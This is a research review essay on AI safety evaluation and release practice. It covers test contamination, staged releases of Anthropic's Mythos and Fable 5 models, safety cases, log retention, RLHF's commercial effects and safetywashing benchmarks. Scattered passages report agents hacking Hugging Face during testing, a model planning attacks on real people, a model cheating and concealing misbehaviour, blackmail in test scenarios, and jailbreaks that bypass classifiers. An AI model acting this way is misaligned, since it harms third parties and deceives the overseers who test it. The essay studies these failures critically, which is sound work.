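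Training a model on aligned examples can also make it less aligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned four models on aligned answers in three areas, and misalignment rose each time in a test of the same area. For one small Llama model, training on privacy raised the misalignment rate in the privacy test to 31.2%. The increase was mostly limited to the area used in training, so a general alignment benchmark would probably have missed it. Researchers who only read the training data, without testing the resulting model, would miss it too.

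### Keeping tests and training apart

Developers can protect a test by keeping it out of training, and they can have one group build the remedies and another check them, but both are harder to do than they sound.

A test can lose its independence when researchers use it to choose between methods, even if it never enters the training data. Kutasov and colleagues reasonably used the honeypots to compare many versions of their datasets, but this left the wider automated assessment as the more independent check. How much a held-out test differs from training also matters. Chen and colleagues tested their remedies for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads) on a new kind of task. For power-seeking, they used unseen games from a benchmark that the agents had already been optimising, which is a much easier test of whether a remedy generalises.

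It helps to have separate teams devise and test a remedy, because the people who devise it usually want it to work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate groups at Anthropic for evaluating alignment, stress-testing it and fixing problems, and tentatively names Sara Price as head of the last. Price is also an author of *Teaching Claude Why*, along with the heads of the other two groups, Samuel Bowman and Evan Hubinger. This overlap is reasonable, since a study of remedies needs people who know how to test them. But having separate teams doesn't keep a test independent if everyone sees the same scores and adjusts the training until the scores improve.

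Restricting access is a more reliable barrier. In the automated search, the hidden benchmark was in a separate computer account that only the evaluation program could read. The agents could submit a model and get back a score on the visible benchmarks.

Companies can also break their own rules by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that let the reward system see Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a separate, smaller error of the same kind. Anthropic disclosed both errors and didn't rely heavily on the written reasoning to assess the risk. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random examples would probably have caught the larger error, and that a couple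 of weeks' work could have produced a fairly reliable safeguard. The smaller error affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, so a spot check would probably have missed it. An automated check could do better by changing only the reasoning in many examples and testing whether the reward changes.

Even a carefully separated test may use an unsuitable judge. In the main Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and graded the answers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's verdict on a newer model partly because the AI judges were so similar to it. If the judges share a blind spot with the model, having another team run the same test won't correct for it.

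### How repeated selection wears out a test

Choosing models by their test scores makes a test less reliable as evidence. The effect is smaller than that of training on the test, but it adds up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes how a developer runs the same evaluations on many versions of a model during training and uses the results to decide what to do next. A developer that continues until most of the tests pass will end up with a model that passes most of the tests, whether or not the model is aligned.

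Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that researchers who repeatedly use a held-out set to decide what to try next can easily fit their methods to that set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows roughly how much error this can add. If researchers choose *k* models without looking at a test of *n* items, the scores should all be accurate to within roughly √(log *k* / *n*). If they use earlier scores to build a new model, the error can grow to roughly √(*k*/*n*). For 100 models and 10,000 items, ignoring constants, the error rises from about 2 percentage points to about 10.

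Real benchmarks have stayed more reliable than the worst case suggests. The same paper cites replications in which popular benchmarks still tracked progress after years of heavy reuse, and argues that they did so because the models people test are so similar. Alignment tests may be less reliable under reuse, because many have only a few hundred items and an AI agent can now try more remedies in a weekend than a research group would once have tried in a year.

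Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the problem in an automated search and separated three causes of false improvements. First, the best of several candidates often scores well partly by luck. Second, more rounds of testing create more chances for luck. Third, later candidates build on whatever scored well before, so the search gradually adapts to the specific questions in the test. Using new questions in every round would remove only the third cause.

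In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that classifies land by its forest cover. With existing ways of deciding which changes to keep, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes weren't real improvements. Their method reveals only whether a change was accepted, not the score, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. It accepted no false improvements, and the final program scored within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. However, the stricter standard makes small, real improvements harder to detect late in a search.

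An alignment team could copy this fairly easily by hiding exact scores from the people or agents who design the training. But the guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same source as the test. Anthropic's test-like scenarios were new questions, and training on them still made the honeypot score misleading, because the models had learned how to behave in that kind of scenario. More honeypots wouldn't have revealed this, so Anthropic needed a different kind of test. Good ones are scarce and sometimes slow. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably.

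## Which safety problems can only be studied or fixed in deployment?

Tests become less useful over time, and the people who write them can't foresee everything customers will do. Real use provides evidence that the people who trained the model didn't design. It is the only good source of evidence on some problems, such as what determined strangers will try over thousands of attempts, or what happens to a job once the people doing it rely on a model. But very few problems can be studied only after a *public* release, and some of the worst could happen before one.

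### Learning from mistakes

Companies release models in quick succession, so a developer can fix one version's problems in the next. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported in March 2026 that this had made some researchers much calmer. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues there that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the nonprofits Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and recover, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. In his view, models cost too much to build, improve too slowly during training and have progressed too smoothly for that.

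Releasing a model to a few people first reduces how often a fault occurs before it is fixed, but the developer takes longer to notice it. Suppose a fault appears in a share *r* of uses, people use the model *N* times a day, and the developer notices the fault after *k* occurrences and then needs *F* days to fix it. The fault will occur about *k* + *NrF* times before the fix. If, to invent some figures, *r* is 1 in 100,000, *k* is 5 and *F* is 10 days, then with a million uses a day the developer notices the fault in about half a day and it occurs about 105 times. With 10,000 uses a day, the developer takes about 50 days to notice the fault, and it occurs about 6 times.

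The calculation is reassuring only if the world can survive the first few occurrences and the developer can recognise them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, still fears that there won't be enough time to iterate before AI reaches human level. Leike himself says researchers are working "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when models become more powerful than people, because they will then be able to do many more things, including hide what they are doing. If a model hides its failures well, the developer may never detect the five needed for the calculation.

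Much of this disagreement is about whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to write exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws, as a step-change from earlier frontier models. That counts against smooth progress in at least one dangerous skill, though Anthropic noticed the jump before it released the model and had time to respond.

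Developers can also iterate without releasing models to customers. According to the same Transformer article, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values "model organisms", which researchers deliberately make misaligned, as a testing ground. The case for gradual improvement is therefore stronger than the case for gradual release. Developers need real users mainly to find failures that they wouldn't think to plant in a test model.

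### Danger before public release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised the focus on safety checks at release. Such checks suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful model can endanger the public before the company releases it. Thieves could steal its weights, or employees could misuse it in secret. AI agents with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy themselves onto outside computers, perhaps even during training.

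These dangers begin at different times. A company can stop public misuse by withdrawing a model, and internal misuse by no longer running it. But the risk of theft begins when the company trains the model, because somebody may then be able to steal the weights even if nobody ever uses them.

METR therefore wants companies to act earlier. It wants them to forecast what a model will be able to do before they build it, and not to build models that their safeguards can't handle. They should also secure the weights before training anything more powerful, test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and monitor the agents working inside the company. METR still thinks testing before release is probably necessary. It also wants companies to disclose dangerous abilities in unreleased models and protect whistleblowers, because the public can't object to a risk it doesn't know about.

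Evaluations can be dangerous too. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A later decision not to release the agents could not have prevented the harm.

Evidence from real use is still just as important. But real use often begins inside the company, so the company's own staff and any embedded evaluators can learn from it first. For example, if agents misbehave while writing a company's code, the evidence will be in its internal records.

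### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic and many of the partners had already been using the model for weeks.

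Most of the evidence for this decision came from Anthropic. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Cheng and colleagues say they were most worried by the model's ability to turn such flaws into components of an attack and combine those components into a complete attack.

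Outsiders could check some of this, because the software's maintainers had confirmed and patched several of the flaws. For many others, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known in April. AISI also tested the model and found it more capable than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. That finding supports caution more clearly than alarm, although GPT-6 Astra later attacked such networks reliably in AISI's Zero Energy test.

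The restricted release could show how useful the model was to defenders and whether they could repair flaws as fast as it found them. The partners had no reason to try to get past safeguards, so Anthropic could learn little from them about how attackers would do it. Anthropic planned to develop those safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

Keeping the model from the public did not reduce the risk of theft, and may have made theft more tempting. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argues that the arrangement concentrated power and risk in one barely regulated company, whose weights had just become much more valuable to steal.

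### Correcting Fable 5 in public

Two months later, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the usual limits on hacking. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with smaller AI systems called classifiers checking for risky requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions.

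This pair of releases allows a comparison that companies used to publish rarely. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that deciding whether to release a model requires test results both with and without safeguards. If a model is dangerous without them but reliably refuses harmful requests with them, a company may be able to offer it through a controlled service, but shouldn't publish its weights. Fable 5 fit that description, according to Anthropic's evidence. With the classifiers on, it made no progress in Anthropic's hacking tests, though those tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers. Over 1,000 hours of such attempts in a public contest produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests, but AISI made progress towards one in a short initial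 test. Bowen and colleagues point out that tests of safeguards can only set a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do, because people keep inventing attacks.

What happened next shows how much a company may change after a release, and why.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5 becomes public | New safeguards |
| 11 June | Anthropic agrees to make hidden limits visible | Criticism from users |
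| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter classifier | A bypass found by Amazon researchers |
| 7 August | Biology requests go to a weaker model far less often | False alarms |
| September | Fable 5.1 allows searches for software flaws | Customer feedback |

The hidden limits applied to people working on frontier AI models. Anthropic wrote in its system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that it would make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user. It would do this by altering prompts, steering the model's internals or applying light fine-tuning, and expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An outside researcher might then have measured a weakened model without knowing it. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Public release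 brought the pressure for this correction, but critics found the problem by reading the system card and might never have found it by using the model. An outside reviewer with a draft of the card could have objected before launch.

The suspension began after Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. The US government responded by barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair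 process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, the bypass gave an attacker very little. However, the company under investigation made that comparison itself, and neither it nor the government had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless coding.

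False alarms were easier to correct. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises about 60% fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards in each coding session. Some of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities, not from better detection.

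Developers therefore learn much more from release about errors that affect harmless requests than about errors that let harmful ones through. A biology student who gets a worse answer about lab results will complain, but a person who gets help with a weapon won't. The improvements in August and September are good evidence that public use helps developers make safeguards less annoying, but weak evidence that it helps make them harder to defeat. To prevent bypasses, Anthropic relies on monitoring, hired attackers and rewards for people who report them, and the last two don't need a public release.

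### Harm outside the model

Even a classifier with a perfect AUC, a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups, would not address most of what safety engineers in other industries study. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that safety belongs to a whole system of people, organisations, incentives and machines. A system can cause an accident even if every component meets its specification.

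One of their examples is a model that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients for the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. The developers had worried about bias, but they didn't see that they had introduced it by choosing to predict cost.

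Another is the Uber test car that killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018. The automated system failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues call a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure a "moral crumple zone". People who only supervise a machine tend to stop paying attention, so putting a human in charge of catching its mistakes may protect the company more than the public. Kroll and colleagues expect the same of a nurse who has to catch a medical chatbot's bad recommendations.

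On this view, researchers sometimes have to fix a workplace instead of a model. A hospital might give the nurse more time, or the authority to ignore the chatbot without writing a justification. Testing the chatbot alone can't show whether either change is necessary. But researchers can look for such problems before patients are harmed. They can watch nurses use the chatbot in a simulated ward, and they can ask whether cost is a sensible measure of illness before anyone builds a system that uses it.

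Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, but this position is harder to accept. Their examples are accidents that investigators explained afterwards, and in most of them the machine had no plan of its own. But in AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 itself planned its attacks on real people. Their approach still explains part of that incident, because either better training or a closed network might have prevented the harm.

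### The dispute over safety cases

Engineers in dangerous industries often have to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks, and AISI has published templates.

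Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from other industries but left out much of the method. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to judge whether a finished model is safe to release, and one influential framework explicitly concentrates on deployment decisions. In other industries, engineers work on the safety case from before the system is built until it is retired. They consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

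In their alternative, the developer first lists hazardous events. For each one, the developer tries to remove the hazard, then to make it less likely or less severe, and finally records the remaining risk and who has accepted it. They work through two examples, deceptive models and models that help with weapons of mass destruction. In the weapons example, a developer would check whether dangerous material had entered the pretraining data, train the model to refuse, and add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. The safety case would also cover monitoring after release. A choice of architecture could count as a hazard too, for instance if it made a model's reasoning harder to read.

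The dispute is partly about what safety cases are for. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks they encourage bad habits of thought and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer could stop testing once it had one persuasive argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes safety cases done badly, which engineers call "paper safety". They say a proper safety case would require the evidence Greenblatt wants and would never be finished.

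They are right that the safety argument can't rest entirely on the release decision, which comes too late. METR reached much the same conclusion by considering theft and internal use. But the comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because engineers know fairly well how the shape of a blade affects an engine. AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do, as Anthropic's first attempts to stop the blackmail showed. A careful record of development is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an engine, though it still helps investigators work out where to look when something goes wrong.

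### Who can see how people use a model

All these approaches need information about real use, and the companies that run the models control most of it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all prompts and answers for its most powerful models for 30 days. Anthropic already kept ordinary consumers' conversations, so the change affected organisations that had paid for "zero data retention", under which a company analyses each exchange and then discards it. Anthropic promised not to train on this data, to use it only for safety, and to log each time an employee looked at it.

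The company had a good reason to want the records. An attacker can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests, and a system that keeps no record of them can't connect them. OpenAI agrees about the problem but proposed a different solution in August. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The text can stay on the customer's computers, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can decrypt.

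Anthropic then moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system, designed with more than 100 business customers, that stores the records in cloud accounts those customers control. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. In June the company had defended the 30-day rule as part of what made Fable 5 safe enough to release, so this was a real concession to privacy that probably weakened detection somewhat.

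Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that warnings under the new system go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer must find staff to deal with them. A bank may do this well, since it knows which employees have a legitimate reason to study malicious code. A small firm may ignore the warnings, and a firm that is itself misusing the model has no reason to act on them. Kroll and colleagues would recognise this as passing responsibility down to the user.

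Privacy rules also limit which harms anyone can study. If a company deletes its records after 30 days, it can't use them to trace a harm that builds up over a year, such as a team losing the ability to check a model's work. Longer storage would help researchers but expose people who never agreed to take part, including patients and clients whose details other people typed in. The records also cover only what passed through the model, so they don't show whether a nurse followed a chatbot's advice or what happened to the patient.

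Customer-held records could give outside researchers a new way to study deployed models. A hospital that controls its own AI logs could let a university compare them with medical outcomes, with patients' consent and without asking an AI company for permission. Researchers would see fewer workplaces than a developer does, but they could find out what people did with the model's answers.

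## Can safety research make dangerous systems easier to build and sell?

Fable 5's safety classifiers helped make the model a product without making it more capable. Some critics think safety research often works this way. They argue that making models easier to control also makes them more useful, which brings in money and speeds up development, and that tests and safety teams give companies credibility they haven't earned.

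### Training from human feedback

The argument about speed usually starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its standard form, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a way to align AI.

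In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) still thought this research had been worth doing. He argued that researchers need a basic solution before they can study how it fails, and that it is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in a system nobody has built. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use much of the same machinery. Turning theory into working systems also teaches researchers skills that later alignment methods will need.

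Christiano didn't think work on RLHF had sped up AI much. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once there was money in it. He thought deliberately leaving AI hard to use was like opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters keep resenting taxes. Doing so might also cause problems later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

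One commenter found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed more of the success to the chat format, which anyone could use, and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become.

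Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16. Neither could check these guesses, and only part of either delay would be due to RLHF.

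Two OpenAI models offered a rough test of RLHF's effect, since the company had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested real but modest differences, though the models may also have differed in their pretraining data. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, also seemed to be a test. One commenter believed that Microsoft had built it without RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't.

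Nobody has since settled the size of the effect, but RLHF clearly had commercial value as well as any safety value. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues that RLHF played a crucial part in ChatGPT's launch by making the chatbot polite enough for users, governments and the media. He argues that the launch then helped start a heavily funded race towards superintelligence.

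Some of the benefits came more slowly than Christiano had hoped. In the comments on his essay, he said the most compelling argument against the early work was that most of the follow-up methods hadn't worked well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need. But RLHF did give researchers realistic failures to study, including the flattery it taught models.

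### When safety work is also product work

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen extends the complaint to most technical safety work at the leading companies. Ellen argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them. Ellen also doubts that safety researchers can catch up while their colleagues keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and concludes that safety researchers shouldn't work at these companies.

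Some current safety research can also make dangerous systems easier to build and sell. An agent that cheats, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, is a safety problem, and customers won't trust it with their code. If Goodfire's method of rewarding models for solving tasks in the right way works on large models, it will help with both problems. Demonstrating danger may also make models more capable. According to one reply to Christiano, the most realistic examples of a model turning on its overseers would rely on the same abilities as a future dangerous system, so building them would advance those abilities.

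In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) worries mainly about the power of AI itself, whoever controls it. Nielsen calls much alignment work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for whatever keeps customers and governments happy. But other people can remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, or build a similar model without them. Nielsen therefore compares aligning a powerful model to making matches safe. Societies protect themselves from fire mainly with building materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than safe matches.

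If companies would pay for alignment anyway, though, one more safety researcher can't speed them up by much. Another commenter applied this to Christiano, arguing that his early work on RLHF made no difference if RLHF was inevitable, and did harm by advancing AI if it wasn't. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His reply is fair, but doing things sooner also brings the harm forward.

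Plenty of safety work adds little or no capability. The remedies from Anthropic's automated search all made models worse at following detailed instructions, and Fable 5's classifiers led to worse answers for biology students. Such work can still help a company sell a model. Suppose a safeguard prevents a share *c* of the failures in each use, but makes the product acceptable enough that people use it *g* times as much. The number of failures is then multiplied by *g*(1 − *c*). If the safeguard prevents half the failures but use triples, failures rise by 50%.

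The safeguard's net effect is better if the company would have released the model without it, or if the new users would otherwise have chosen a rival's less safe product, because the safeguard then leads to less additional use while still preventing failures. Ellen's critics similarly argue that if a safety-minded researcher turns down a job, the company will hire someone who cares less about safety.

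### Safety scores that follow capability

The objection about unearned credibility is called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting capability improvements as safety improvements. They suspected that many safety benchmarks made this easy, because a developer could raise its score just by training a larger model.

To find out, they took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and put the tests on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation in scores and gave each model a single capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation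 is 100% if the rankings match and −100% if one reverses the other.

In these results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
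| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| TAP | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half the safety benchmarks mostly followed general capability and the computing power used in training. Tests of what a model knows about ethics tended to follow capability, while tests of how it behaves did not.

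Some of the correlation may arise because companies that can afford larger models can also afford more alignment training. This can't explain all of it, because base models, which have had no such training, still showed a correlation of 69.7% on TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues are less convincing about the weapons test at the bottom of the table. They consider it hard to misuse because more capable models do worse on it, but a strong negative correlation also means that capability largely determines the score, so a developer could do well by building a weak model.

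A benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still be useful if researchers compare versions of the same model. Anthropic's researchers did this when they tested Claude Sonnet 4 before and after training on ethical advice, so model size couldn't explain any difference. A company that compares this year's model with last year's may credit its safety work for a gain that came from greater capability. Ren and colleagues warn that rules about using a benchmark properly tend to erode once it becomes popular.

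Later research supports the general suspicion, though not any fixed set of percentages. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. On average, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, and for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation to capability was negative.

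In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report with a new model.

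Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models classify records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, rewards catching unsafe records and penalises false alarms, but gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2*π*/(1 + *π*). In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

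Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at completing tasks but, if anything, worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding these behaviors was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 in a larger group of 40, so the relation may be weak. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several other benchmarks whose creators found more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. Developers of agents therefore can't count on a larger model to score better on safety.

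### Lending a good name

Outsiders can contribute to safetywashing as easily as a company's own staff. Academics and nonprofits wrote many of the benchmarks that companies quote, but they can't control how companies use them. BBQ includes unambiguous questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 76.8% between capability and scores on the unambiguous questions, and criticised Google DeepMind for presenting such scores as a measure of safety. They blame safetywashing partly on public relations, partly on researchers who describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants, and partly on a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research.

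An external evaluation can also work as an endorsement. OpenAI could truthfully say that SecureBio had tested Astra before its release, and few readers would know how little time the testers had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on red-teaming with the phrase "Silver Bullet or Security Theater" in its title. Ellen similarly complains that interpretability's attractive pictures of a model's insides can reassure people without making the model safer.

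A safety reputation may also draw attention away from harm already happening. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current chatbots. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf accuses the company of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety".

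But disclosure can alarm people as well as reassure them. METR reported that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and that the model had concealed misbehaviour, findings that are unlikely to help sell the model. Criticism prompted by Anthropic's own system card forced the company to make Fable 5's hidden limits visible.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's statement horrified the writer Cal Newport, who responded in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Such candour doesn't reassure everyone, but it may persuade some readers that the company is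 honest, or that its products are extraordinarily powerful.

### What evidence would help

A developer could measure the commercial effect of a safety technique by training the same model with and without it, offering both versions through the same product, and comparing how much people use them. That would give a reasonable estimate of *g*. The argument over RLHF relied on weaker evidence, namely two dissimilar models, a badly behaved chatbot and some educated guesses. Even a well-run experiment would measure only demand for one product, not how much its success led rivals to invest.

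Researchers could study how evaluations affect a company's credibility by showing investors, business customers or legislators different versions of a system card. One version might include a thorough outside evaluation, another a rushed one, and a third an evaluation with bad results. If readers trusted the company equally after the thorough and the rushed evaluations, the company would be gaining unearned trust from the rushed one. If bad results made readers more cautious, disclosure would be working as intended. For now, both sides argue mostly from anecdotes like Newport's reaction.

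It is hardest to find out whether an evaluation makes a release possible, because that depends on what the company would have done without it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, according to a TechCrunch article cited in *Frontier AI Auditing*, so a published report wasn't a condition of that release. A year later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview partly because of its own tests of the model. These two decisions can't show what usually happens. Internal records of release decisions would be much better evidence, especially if they included the company's plans before it saw the test results.

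## Do safety researchers employed by AI companies change what the companies do?

Safety researchers inside AI companies clearly change their employers' training methods and safeguards. Anthropic, for example, applied its work on blackmail to models that people now use. It is much harder to show that safety staff have made a company give up something it wanted, such as an early release, because companies rarely publish what they planned before anyone objected. Far more public detail is available about cases where safety staff were overruled or lost their jobs.

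The answer matters to people who worry about AI and have to decide whether to work for a company that is building it.

### The case for taking the job

Some experiments need an unreleased model's weights, or more computing power than a university or nonprofit can afford. Researchers employed by the company can also make changes that an outsider could only recommend.

Safety researchers employed by AI companies can also try to persuade the people in charge, whom few outsiders could reach. In summer 2026 Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He posted an outsider's proposal in a staff chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. He and others then wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times' *The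 signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

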